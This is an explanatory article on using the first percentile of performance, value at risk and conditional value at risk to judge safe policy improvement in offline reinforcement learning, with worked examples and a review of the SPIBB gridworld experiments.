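# The first percentile of performance as a measure of safety in reinforcement learning from limited data

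## Learning from limited data and the risk of a policy worse than the baseline

The first percentile of performance measures how badly a reinforcement learning method can perform when it learns from a small, fixed dataset. Researchers repeat the whole experiment many times, each time with newly drawn data, and report the performance that 99% of the repetitions reach or exceed. They report it alongside the average because a method that improves on the existing policy (the decision rule already in use) on average can still occasionally produce a much worse one. The measure is used in research on *safe policy improvement*, which aims to learn from a fixed dataset a policy that, with high probability, is not much worse than the existing one.

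### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. At each step, an agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes a *state*, picks an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. In a telephone booking system, the state might be the conversation so far, the action might be the next reply, and the reward might be 1 if the caller gets the right booking. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

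The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition function P and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

An *episode* is one pass from the starting state to the end of the task. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set γ to 0.95 in their experiments on small environments, so that a reward of 1 arriving after ten steps adds about 0.60 to the return. Returns differ from episode to episode, since the environment and often the policy involve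 chance. The *performance* of a policy π in an environment M is the expected return from the starting state:

ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Performance is therefore a single number for each policy in a given environment, however much the individual episodes vary.

### Learning without trials

In online reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and learns from the results. In offline learning, which older papers call batch learning, the method must produce a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded steps (state, action, reward, next state), without further contact with the environment. In principle, nobody sees the policy act before it is deployed. However, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues found in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) that designers of offline methods often tune them with extensive online tests that they do not document.

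Offline learning suits tasks in which trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, give dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as examples. Such tasks usually have a policy in use already, such as a hand-written dialogue script or a clinic's routine. The data usually come from running this *baseline policy*. It sets the standard for the new policy because a practitioner can keep the baseline's performance at no risk by changing nothing. A bad update can also stay in effect for a long time. Laroche and colleagues point out that many agents run on numerous devices that nobody can patch quickly, and that the outcome of a treatment or a crop plan may take years to appear.

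### How a small dataset produces a bad policy

The most direct offline method builds an *estimated model* of the environment from counts. For each state and action, it estimates the probability of each next state as the number of times that state followed, divided by the number of times the action was taken in that state. It estimates the reward as the average of the observed rewards. The method, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, then returns the optimal policy of the estimated model, without accounting for how many observations support each estimate.

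A task with one state and one decision shows how learning from limited data can produce a policy worse than the baseline. The dataset contains hundreds of trials of the baseline action, which has an average reward of 0.4. It contains only one trial of a rare action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its true average reward is 0.1. In 90% of such datasets, the single trial gives 0, so Basic RL estimates the rare action's value as 0 and keeps the baseline action. In the other 10% of datasets, the trial gives 1, so Basic RL estimates the value as 1 and switches to the rare action, although its true average reward is only a quarter of the baseline's.

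A little more data can make this worse. With two trials, one success gives an estimate of 0.5, which still beats 0.4, so a success in either trial is enough for the switch. The danger recedes only as the trials accumulate:

| Trials of the rare action | Successes that cause a switch | Share of datasets with a switch | Mean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.370 |
| 2 | 1 or more | 19% | 0.343 |
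| 3 | 2 or more | 2.8% | 0.392 |
| 10 | 5 or more | 0.16% | 0.400 |

The risk also grows with the number of actions. If the dataset holds one trial each of ten such rare actions, the chance that at least one yields a reward is 65%. One lucky result is enough to mislead Basic RL, because it selects the highest estimate. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) derives a general form of this problem. Because a naive method may overrate some policy, guaranteeing that it picks a nearly optimal one may require data informative about the value of every policy, including the bad ones.

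In the example so far, Basic RL could not improve on the baseline, and its mean performance fell below it. If the baseline policy instead splits its choices evenly between an action worth 0.3 and an action worth 0.5, its performance is still 0.4 (the rare action is too rare to matter), but the dataset now contains plenty of evidence that the second action is better. With one trial of the rare action, Basic RL returns a policy worth 0.5 in nine datasets out of ten and a policy worth 0.1 in the tenth. The mean is 0.46, a clear improvement on the baseline, so anyone who looked only at the mean would recommend the method despite the one-in-ten chance of a policy far worse than the baseline.

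In longer tasks, overestimating one action also raises the estimated value of every state that leads to it, because a state's value depends on the states that follow. The optimal policy of the estimated model then favors paths to that action. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same mechanism in current offline methods, where value estimates for actions that are rare in the data rely on extrapolation and the error can propagate through learning.

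A large dataset doesn't necessarily help either. Laroche and colleagues observed that a baseline policy may take some actions so rarely that even large datasets contain them only once or twice. Some combinations of state and action never occur, and the programmer has to supply a default value for them. Laroche and colleagues tried an optimistic default, got very poor policies, and used a pessimistic one for their published results. Their main remedy, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), copies the baseline policy wherever the dataset has too few samples.

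### Runs and the two kinds of chance

A *run* is one repetition of the whole experiment, which means drawing a fresh dataset, training a policy on it, and measuring that policy's performance in the true environment. In the example with the split baseline, a run yields 0.5 or 0.1. Laroche and colleagues did 100,000 such runs in their experiments on small environments.

Chance in the dataset affects which policy a run produces, and chance within an episode affects the return even when the policy stays the same. The first percentile of performance concerns chance in the dataset, because each run contributes its ρ, which already averages out the chance in single episodes. The worst 1% of episodes can fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Suppose that the action worth 0.5 pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. Half of all episodes then pay nothing under the good policy, and nine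 in ten pay nothing under the bad policy. The worst 1% of episodes are all zero under both, although the good policy is five times as good.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) explicitly separates two kinds of risk. "Risk across runs" is the average of the worst final performances over many training runs, and "risk across fixed-policy rollouts" applies the same calculation to repeated episodes of one trained policy. The runs differ in random seeds and settings, not in offline datasets, but the distinction also applies when the datasets differ. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adopts it, measuring consistency over training runs and worst-case loss over rollouts of each trained policy.

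The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar distinction between parametric uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true model, and internal uncertainty, which is chance within the process. It places the "percentile criterion" of Delage and Mannor (2010) under parametric uncertainty. That criterion is related to the run-based percentile, but Delage and Mannor hold the dataset fixed and let the environment vary over the models that are plausible given the data, whereas a run-based experiment, such as the one-decision example, holds the environment fixed and varies the dataset.

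Training a neural network adds randomness beyond that in the data. In a preliminary test on a single dataset, Laroche and colleagues found that DQN, a standard neural-network method, produced very different policies depending on the random seed. A bad run may therefore be due as much to the seed as to the data.

The usual summaries do not show such runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained online agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs of a common algorithm failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failures. A standard error is even less useful, because it shrinks towards zero as runs are added while the spread between runs stays the same. The mean may not describe any run either, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*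 (2023) notes of 50 trained agents. In the example, the mean is 0.46, but no dataset leads to a policy with that value.

Tanaka and Mahmood consider this variation more pressing online than offline because an online agent poses real-world risks while it learns. That seems right about training, but it is less reassuring about deployment, because an offline learner's policy may be used before anyone has tested it.

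### Two meanings of "safe"

In safe policy improvement, "safe" means not worse than the baseline policy. Simão and colleagues state the requirement as

P( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here M* is the true environment, π_b is the baseline policy, and π is the new policy. The *allowed loss* ζ is how far π's performance may fall below π_b's, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger shortfall.

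Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses the word "safe" differently. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the field as adding constraints on the agent's behavior or on outcomes in the environment. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) adopts the strictest version, in which the agent's state must lie within a permitted set at every time step. Laroche and colleagues call safety an "overloaded term".

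A policy can improve on the baseline and still be dangerous, or avoid harm and perform worse than the baseline. If a delivery robot falls down a staircase on one trip in fifty under its baseline policy, a new policy that falls just as often but delivers faster counts as a safe improvement, even though the robot is still unsafe near stairs. A robot that never leaves its charging dock never falls, but it performs far worse than the baseline. Harm affects ρ only to the extent that the designer included it in the reward, and even then a gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

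Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) argue in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPIBB guarantees approximate improvement over a policy that its users assume to be safe, but does not bound the actual safety of the resulting policy. They combine SPIBB with a shield, which removes actions too likely to lead to unsafe states.

### A property of the method, measured in a simulator

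The first percentile of performance describes a learning method, not the particular policy it produces. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) writes the learning algorithm as a, the data as D and the resulting solution as a(D). Because D is random, a(D) is random too, so a requirement on the probability of a bad solution is a requirement on a. An algorithm that meets this requirement can still return a bad solution.

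They tested the idea on insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the dose before a meal. In 200 trials with a detailed metabolic simulator, a standard algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the initial treatment, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. Their own algorithm never did so, though zero failures in 200 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A doctor with records from one patient would get one policy from one dataset. The doctor could use the simulated trials to estimate how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, but not to determine whether this policy is bad. The unlucky dataset in the one-decision example has the same problem, because the single trial that gave a reward of 1 looks exactly like a trial of an action that always gives a reward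 of 1.

Computing the percentile requires many fresh datasets from the same environment and the true performance of every policy trained on them, and a practitioner in the offline setting has neither. Researchers therefore work in small environments with known transition probabilities, where they can calculate ρ directly, or in simulators, where they estimate it from episodes. These estimates are noisy. When Simão and colleagues repeatedly evaluated one fixed baseline policy in a helicopter simulator, the scores averaged 2.27 and their first percentile was 2.18, although the policy's true performance had not changed. Outside a simulator the noise is harder to remove, because each test episode uses resources and, as Jackson and colleagues stress, yields only one noisy reading of the expected return. Someone choosing a method for a clinic or a farm has to rely on a percentile from a simulated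 task, which is informative only to the extent that the task, its baseline policy and the size of its datasets resemble the real ones.

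## How the first percentile is defined and how many runs it takes

Each of n runs produces a trained policy with performance ρ. Researchers sort the n values of ρ from lowest to highest, and the first percentile is the value at rank n/100, which is the 10th lowest of 1,000 runs or the 1,000th lowest of 100,000. The *worst-1% average* is the mean of all the values up to that rank, so it also reflects how bad the runs below the first percentile are.

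For the formal definition, let X be the performance of the policy from a random run. The first percentile is the largest value t that X reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 99%. In finance this quantity goes by the name *value at risk*, and Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it for any level α as

VaR_α[X] = sup{ t : P(X ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α }

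where "sup" means the largest such t. The first percentile is the case α = 0.01. Read literally, the formula picks the 11th lowest of 1,000 runs, because exactly 990 runs reach or exceed that value, while 991 reach the 10th. Statistical packages differ on this offset of one rank, and some interpolate between neighboring values, but the choice rarely matters with thousands of runs.

The worst-1% average is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 1% level, also known as expected shortfall. It can't exceed the first percentile, since all the values it averages are at or below that percentile.

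The names in the literature are easy to confuse. In an early draft of the SPIBB paper, Laroche and colleagues assessed safety with a "worst-centile measure", which was the mean of the worst 1% of runs. They renamed it 1%-CVaR in the published version. A year later, Simão and colleagues plotted the 1%-quantile, which is the first percentile itself, and noted the change in a footnote. A reader who compares the plots directly may therefore mistake the change of measure for an improvement in safety.

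### A worked example with 1,000 runs

Suppose the baseline policy has a performance of 2.0 and two methods complete 1,000 runs each. Method A returns a policy with a performance of 3.0 in 970 runs and −1.0 in the other 30. Method B returns a policy with a performance of 2.5 in 995 runs and −1.0 in the other 5.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.88 | 2.48 |
| First percentile | −1.0 | 2.5 |
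| Worst-1% average | −1.0 | 0.75 |
| Runs below the baseline | 30 | 5 |

A's mean is 0.40 higher than B's, but its first percentile is a failing score because its 30 failures fill all ten of the lowest ranks. B's failures fill only the five lowest ranks, so the value at rank 10 is an ordinary success. B's first percentile would still be 2.5 if the five failed policies had scored −1,000.

The worst-1% average does reflect B's failures. B's ten lowest runs are five failures and five successes, so the average is (5 × (−1.0) + 5 × 2.5) / 10 = 0.75. If each failure scored −1,000 instead, the average would drop to about −499. However, no policy that B returned scored 0.75, and ten mediocre policies that each scored 0.75 would give the same average.

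Neither tail measure reflects how many runs fail once failures fill the worst 1%. If A failed in 300 runs instead of 30, its first percentile and its worst-1% average would both stay at −1.0, while its mean would fall to 1.8, below the baseline. The mean and the tail measures therefore have to be reported together, and the share of runs below the baseline adds information that none of them provides.

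### Normalized performance

Scores from different environments have different scales, so researchers often rescale them:

normalized performance = (ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)) / (ρ(π\*) − ρ(π_b))

Here π is the trained policy, π_b the baseline policy and π\* the optimal policy. The baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. No policy can score above 1, but one can score far below −1 if the baseline is close to optimal. If the optimal policy in the example is worth 4.0, A's successes score 0.5, B's successes score 0.25, and the failures of both score −1.5.

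Within a single environment with a single baseline, normalizing the scores only rescales the first percentile, because the runs keep their order. Normalization becomes necessary when the environment changes from run to run. In one set of experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated a new random environment, baseline policy and dataset for every run, and Simão and colleagues reproduced that design. A run can then land in the worst 1% because its dataset was unlucky or because its environment was hard, and the percentile alone doesn't separate the two.

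The denominator also affects how bad a loss looks. The random-environment experiments place the baseline at a chosen fraction η of the distance from a uniformly random policy to the optimal one. The gap between baseline and optimum is 90% of that distance at η = 0.1 but only 10% at η = 0.9, so the same absolute loss is nine times as large after normalization at η = 0.9. A policy with a normalized performance of −0.5 at η = 0.9 is still 85% of the way from random to optimal, and Laroche and colleagues describe −0.5 as still a good performance in that setting.

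The formula also requires the optimal policy's performance, which researchers can compute exactly in an environment with a few dozen states. Both groups report raw scores for the helicopter simulator, whose states are continuous.

### The link to safe policy improvement

Under the criterion for safe policy improvement, the new policy's performance in the true environment M\* may fall more than the allowed loss ζ below the baseline's with a probability of at most δ. With δ = 0.01, at least 99% of runs must reach the baseline's performance minus ζ. Because the first percentile is the largest value that at least 99% of runs reach, this is the same as requiring that

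first percentile ≥ ρ(π_b, M\*) − ζ

On a plot of normalized performance with no allowed loss, the test is whether the first percentile lies at or above zero.

If the 1,000 runs in the example represent the methods' true behavior, Method B meets the criterion at δ = 0.01 with no allowed loss, since 99.5% of its runs beat the baseline. Method A meets it only with an allowed loss of 3.0, the difference between the baseline's 2.0 and A's first percentile of −1.0. Requiring the worst-1% average to reach the baseline is a stricter test. Any method that passes it also meets the criterion at δ = 0.01, but a method can meet the criterion without passing it, as B does with a worst-1% average of 0.75.

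A proof can establish the criterion without any runs, and Laroche and colleagues supply one for the basic version of SPIBB. It guarantees the criterion with an allowed loss of

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − ( ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) )

V_max is an upper bound on the size of any return, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N∧ is the count threshold, the number of samples below which SPIBB copies the baseline policy. The last bracket is the new policy's improvement in the estimated model M̂. More samples per action shrink the first term, and a larger estimated improvement offsets it.

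The first term is often too large for the guarantee to be useful. The main test environment is a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where γ is 0.95 and every return lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.01 and a count threshold of 20, one of the values tested, the first term is about 132. No policy in that grid can fall more than 1 below the baseline, so the guarantee rules out no outcome. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 35 million samples for each action in each state. At the thresholds people use, the evidence that SPIBB is safe therefore comes from the lower tail of returns measured across runs.

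### The percentile criterion and its different probability

The name "percentile" entered this literature with a different quantity. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, started from the observation that a strategy computed from an estimated model often performs very differently from what its designer expected. Their *percentile criterion* looks for the policy with the best high-confidence lower bound y on its performance:

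maximize y over π and y, subject to P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the one dataset at hand. M is a random environment drawn from the Bayesian *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible environment given prior beliefs and the data. Lobo and colleagues note that this amounts to maximizing the value at risk of ρ. The formula is thus the same as for the first percentile of runs, but X now varies with the environment rather than the dataset.

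The one-decision task from the previous section shows how the two probabilities differ. The baseline action is worth 0.4, which we can treat as known because it rests on hundreds of trials. The dataset contains one trial of the rare action, which happened to pay 1. If an analyst initially considered every success probability p between 0 and 1 equally likely, p now has density 2p, so the probability that p is at least y is 1 − y². At δ = 0.01, the lower bound for the rare action is y = 0.1, which is below 0.4, so the criterion keeps the baseline action. At δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.447, and the criterion switches to the rare action.

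If the experiment is repeated with the true environment held fixed, and the rare action pays off with probability 0.1, the trial gives 1 in 10% of datasets. An analyst using δ = 0.2 switches in every one of these, and each time the claimed bound of 0.447 is false, because the action is worth 0.1. The analyst's calculation is still correct. Among all the environments that the prior allows, weighted by how well they explain a success, 84% make the rare action worth more than 0.4. The 80% confidence holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, so it can fail in a particular environment, as it does here.

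*Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) calls a guarantee Bayesian when it is conditional on the dataset and frequentist when it is conditional on the true transition probabilities. Repeated runs in a fixed environment measure the frequentist probability. A good first percentile in those runs doesn't imply that the method satisfies the percentile criterion, or vice versa. Experiments that draw a new environment for each run average over environments as well as datasets, so they fall between the two. They resemble the Bayesian average only to the extent that the distribution used to generate environments resembles the analyst's prior.

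The SPIBB work moves between the Bayesian and frequentist versions. Laroche and colleagues begin with the percentile criterion, restated relative to the baseline, and describe their bounds as Bayesian. Yet they set the width of their set of plausible environments using concentration inequalities, which limit how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true one. The probability in these inequalities is over datasets, and Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, use such inequalities for the frequentist version of their guarantees. Simão and colleagues state the criterion with M\* fixed, which is the version that repeated runs can test.

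Maximizing the percentile criterion is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore usually construct a set of environments that contains the true one with high probability, and choose the policy that performs best in the worst of them. This can be much more cautious than the criterion requires. In an example by Lobo and colleagues with one uncertain transition, a standard set of this kind guarantees a return of 0.025, while they give the 80%-confidence bound itself as 0.17. Computing the run-based percentile requires no optimization, only sorting the results of a large number of runs.

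### How many runs it takes

Each run has a 1% chance of landing in the worst 1% of all possible runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs lands there is 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Chance that no run is in the worst 1% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 299 | just under 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Five or ten runs give almost no information about the first percentile. With 100 runs, the first percentile of the sample is the worst run, and in more than a third of such experiments even that run is better than the true first percentile, the value that infinitely many runs would give. With at least 299 runs, a researcher can claim with 95% confidence that the true first percentile is no lower than the worst run observed. This lower bound is usable as a safety claim, although it may be far below the true value.

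Estimating the value, as opposed to bounding it, takes more. Let K be the number of runs, out of 1,000, that fall below the true first percentile. K follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(1000, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 1,000. The mean of K is 10 and its standard deviation is √(1000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. The true first percentile lies between the 4th and the 17th lowest run exactly when K is between 4 and 16. The probability that K is 3 or less is 1.0%, and the probability that it is 17 or more is 2.6%, so the interval from the 4th to the 17th lowest run contains the true value with a probability of about 96%. No narrower interval inside it reaches 95%.

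How much this matters depends on how far apart those runs are. For Method A, the 4th and 17th lowest runs are both −1.0, so the estimate is secure. For Method B, the 4th lowest is −1.0 and the 17th lowest is 2.5, so the interval runs from failure to success. If B's true failure rate were exactly 1%, an experiment with 1,000 runs would still show five or fewer failures 6.6% of the time. B's first percentile of 2.5 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, which readers can see only if they check how close the failures come to rank 10.

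The worst-1% average is also noisy. Each additional failure of Method B lowers it by 0.35. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the number of failures in 1,000 runs has a standard deviation of 2.2. The worst-1% average would then vary by about 0.8 between experiments, which is as large as the reported value of 0.75. Rarer and more extreme failures make it noisier, because a few runs then determine its value.

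As the number of runs, n, grows, the 95% interval covers more ranks but a smaller share of the runs. Its width as a fraction of n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 runs, the interval extends from about the 80th to the 120th lowest run, and with 100,000 from about the 940th to the 1,060th. The value reported as the first percentile of 100,000 runs is therefore very likely between the true 0.94th and 1.06th percentiles.

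Researchers came to use more runs. Laroche and colleagues used 1,000 in their early draft and 100,000 in the published paper, and Simão and colleagues used 250,000 in their small environments so that any difference visible in a plot would be statistically significant. So many runs are practical only where training takes little compute. In the grid experiments, Laroche and colleagues tested ten dataset sizes, so 100,000 repetitions required a million datasets, and they had to train a million policies with each method for each value of its settings. Even with 1,000 runs in the draft, they gave the computing demands of the worst-case evaluation as one reason for choosing such a small environment.

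These calculations also assume that runs are independent, so each run needs its own dataset. In their helicopter experiments, Laroche and colleagues trained 15 networks on each of 20 datasets, which gives 300 policies but only 20 draws of data. For failures that come from the dataset and not from the random seed, the relevant sample size is therefore 20, and the chance that none of the 20 datasets is among the unluckiest 1% is 82%.

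The other condition is that researchers use separate runs to select a method's settings and to report its tail. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings, all equally risky, with a separate batch of 100 runs for each. The chance that at least one batch contains no run from the worst 1% is about 99%. If the researcher then chooses the setting whose worst run is best, they are choosing a lucky batch, and the setting's first percentile will look better than it is. Using a fresh batch of runs for the chosen setting removes the problem.

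Researchers commonly train every method on the same datasets. In the pseudocode of Laroche and colleagues, for example, all the algorithms train on each generated dataset, so no method gets a higher mean just because it received luckier data. The percentiles don't preserve this pairing, because each method's runs are sorted separately. The datasets on which one method does worst may differ from those on which another does worst.

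### Why 1%?

The 1% level has no special status in the theory. Behzadian and colleagues describe δ as adjustable, with 0 corresponding to the worst case and 0.5 to the median. They say a small value such as 0.05 is common in practice because it gives a meaningful guarantee without excessive caution. Laroche and colleagues report averages over the worst 10%, 1% and 0.1% of runs in their grid experiments, while work with neural networks usually goes no lower than the worst 10%.

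The choice of percentile can determine which method looks safe. In the 1,000-run example, the ranking reverses at the fifth percentile. The 50th lowest run is a success worth 3.0 for Method A but is worth only 2.5 for Method B, so A ranks first, as it does by the mean. Percentiles above the third don't reflect A's 3% failure rate. Averages over the worst runs are less sensitive to the level chosen. Over the worst 5% of runs, A averages 0.6 and B averages 2.15. Over the worst 10%, A averages 1.8, still below the baseline, and B averages about 2.3.

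A stricter level costs more runs. The table gives the number of runs at which the chance of missing the tail altogether drops below 5%:

| Tail of interest | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 29 |
| Worst 5% | 59 |
| Worst 1% | 299 |
| Worst 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are the minimum numbers of runs needed to see the tail at all. A reliable estimate needs several times as many, as the interval for 1,000 runs shows. A group that can train a large network only 50 times would do better to report the tenth percentile than a "first percentile" that is actually the minimum of 50 values.

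However, a failed policy can also cause harm that the reward doesn't include. Suppose that this harm is equivalent to c points of performance for each failed policy in the example. A's mean then becomes 2.88 − 0.03c and B's becomes 2.4825 − 0.005c. B is the better choice once c exceeds about 16, which is 16 times what a successful run of A gains over the baseline. For a recommendation system that engineers can roll back within an hour, A may well be the sensible choice despite its first percentile. For a treatment policy whose results take years to appear, the extra harm could easily exceed 16 points.

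How often people will use the method matters too. If 100 clinics each train a policy on their own records with a method that fails in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of them gets a bad policy is 63%, assuming their datasets are independent. If one company uses the method to train a single policy and installs it on 100,000 devices, there is a 1% chance that every device gets a bad policy. The first percentile is the same in both cases, but a company that couldn't survive that failure has reason to look further into the tail than 1%, which would take thousands of runs.

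## Gridworld and random environments: good averages that hide bad runs (2019)

Laroche and colleagues compared six learning methods by their mean performance and by their average over the worst 1% of runs. In the first environment, a small grid, two methods tied for the best mean. One method's worst-1% average stayed above the baseline policy's performance, but the other sometimes returned a policy that performed far worse than the baseline when the dataset was small.

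### The methods that do not copy the baseline

Basic RL, which returns the optimal policy of the estimated model, makes no allowance for thin evidence. Three other methods in the comparison do.

RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward before it solves the model:

adjusted reward = R̂(x, a) − κ / √N(x, a)

R̂(x, a) is the average observed reward of action a in state x, N(x, a) is how many times the dataset contains that action in that state, and κ scales the penalty. The penalty is κ for an action with one sample and a tenth of κ for an action with 100. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed the method in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) and derived the penalty from an error bound. Laroche and colleagues calculate that this bound would set κ to about 100 in their grid, where the largest reward is 1, so they searched for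 a workable value by trial instead.

The robust MDP method picks the policy that performs best in the least favorable environment that is still plausible given the data.

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed in 2015, splits the dataset in two, trains a policy on the first part and blends it with the baseline in eleven proportions, from none of the baseline to all of it. It then estimates each blend's performance from the second part, giving more weight to recorded episodes that the blend makes more likely, and returns the blend with the highest lower confidence bound. Laroche and colleagues found that the best compromise between average performance and performance in the worst runs came from a confidence level of only 10%, at which the lower bound should exceed the true performance nine times in ten.

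In their original form, RaMDP and the robust MDP method end with a safety test and return the baseline policy if the new policy fails it. In these experiments the new policy failed every time, so both methods would have returned the baseline in every run, which is safe but gives no improvement. Laroche and colleagues therefore switched the test off. The full methods would have prevented the bad runs they report for these two methods.

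### SPIBB step by step

SPIBB works in three steps:

1. Count how often the dataset contains each action in each state.
2. Wherever an action has fewer than N∧ samples in a state, copy the baseline policy's probability for it.
3. Distribute the remaining probability among the well-sampled actions so that the policy performs as well as possible in the estimated model.

The third step takes several rounds, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does later. In each round, SPIBB computes the value of every action under the current policy and then updates the policy in every state. It repeats this until nothing changes. Microsoft Research's blog post *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* sums up the rule as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it".

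SPIBB has two versions. Πb-SPIBB follows the steps above exactly, and the safety proof applies to it. Π≤b-SPIBB can take a rarely sampled action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Laroche and colleagues illustrate one update with four actions in a single state. The last three columns show the probability each method gives each action, with Basic RL added for comparison.

| Action | Estimated value | Samples | Baseline | Basic RL | Πb-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
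|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | too few | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | too few | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Basic RL always chooses action 4, which has the highest estimate but too little evidence. If its true value is 0 and the other three estimates are right, the baseline is worth 1.8 in this state, Basic RL 0, Πb-SPIBB 2.2 and Π≤b-SPIBB 2.4. Both versions of SPIBB still take the bad action 20% of the time, as the baseline does, but they improve on the baseline by moving probability from action 2 to action 3.

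The same table shows why the proof does not extend to Π≤b-SPIBB. If the true value of action 1 is instead 10 and the other estimates are right, the baseline is worth 3.5, because it takes action 1 a tenth of the time. Πb-SPIBB keeps taking it at that rate and reaches 3.9. Π≤b-SPIBB drops the action because of a bad estimate and falls to 3.2, below the baseline.

### The grid

The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a 5 × 5 grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. It can go up, down, left or right. Each action moves it in the intended direction with a probability of 75%, in the opposite direction with 5%, and to each side with 10%. The optimal policy has a performance of 0.6, which at a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 10 steps. The baseline is a fixed policy that chooses its actions partly at random, and its performance of 0.4 corresponds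 to about 18 steps. The lowest possible performance is 0, or −2 after normalization, which is the performance of a policy that never reaches the goal.

In each of 100,000 repetitions, Laroche and colleagues generated datasets of ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories (recorded episodes), and trained every method on each dataset.

RaMDP and Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean performance, with Πb-SPIBB close behind. Basic RL also beat the baseline on average, but it fell well short of the optimum and did not improve steadily with more data. HCPI was more cautious than Basic RL on small datasets and slightly better on large ones. The robust MDP method did worst, often returning policies that stay in the middle of the grid, where the data are plentiful and the estimates precise, and never head for the goal.

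The worst-1% averages separate the two leaders, whose means gave no reason to prefer either. Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline, whereas RaMDP fell below it on small datasets because some of its runs ended in catastrophic policies. Πb-SPIBB was slightly unsafe only when the count threshold was low and the dataset had just 10 trajectories. HCPI was nearly safe. Basic RL did badly, at times even on very large datasets, and the robust MDP method scored too low to appear on the chart. Raising SPIBB's count threshold to 20 made both versions more cautious, but they still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

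### Why Basic RL fails even with a lot of data

Even ten thousand trajectories from a grid with 25 states and 4 actions can contain only one or two samples of an action that the baseline rarely takes.

In a square in the middle of the grid, moving up or right brings the agent closer to the goal. The action "down" does this only by accident, with a probability of 15% (5% for slipping upward and 10% for slipping right). Suppose the dataset contains "down" only once in this square, and the agent slipped upward that time. In the estimated model, "down" then always moves the agent up. The action "up" has many samples, so the model gives it a realistic 85% chance of moving the agent closer. Basic RL therefore chooses "down" every time the agent is in that square, although in the true environment this takes the agent away from the goal 85% of the time.

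A larger dataset can make such an accident more likely. The table below gives approximate probabilities for an action that the baseline takes in a given square about once per 1,000 trajectories.

| Trajectories | Action absent | One or two samples | Three or more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | almost never |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

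With 10 trajectories, the action is usually absent from the dataset, and Basic RL avoids it because the default value is pessimistic. With 1,000, the dataset usually contains just enough examples of the action to mislead Basic RL. By 10,000, the danger has shifted from this action to actions ten times as rare.

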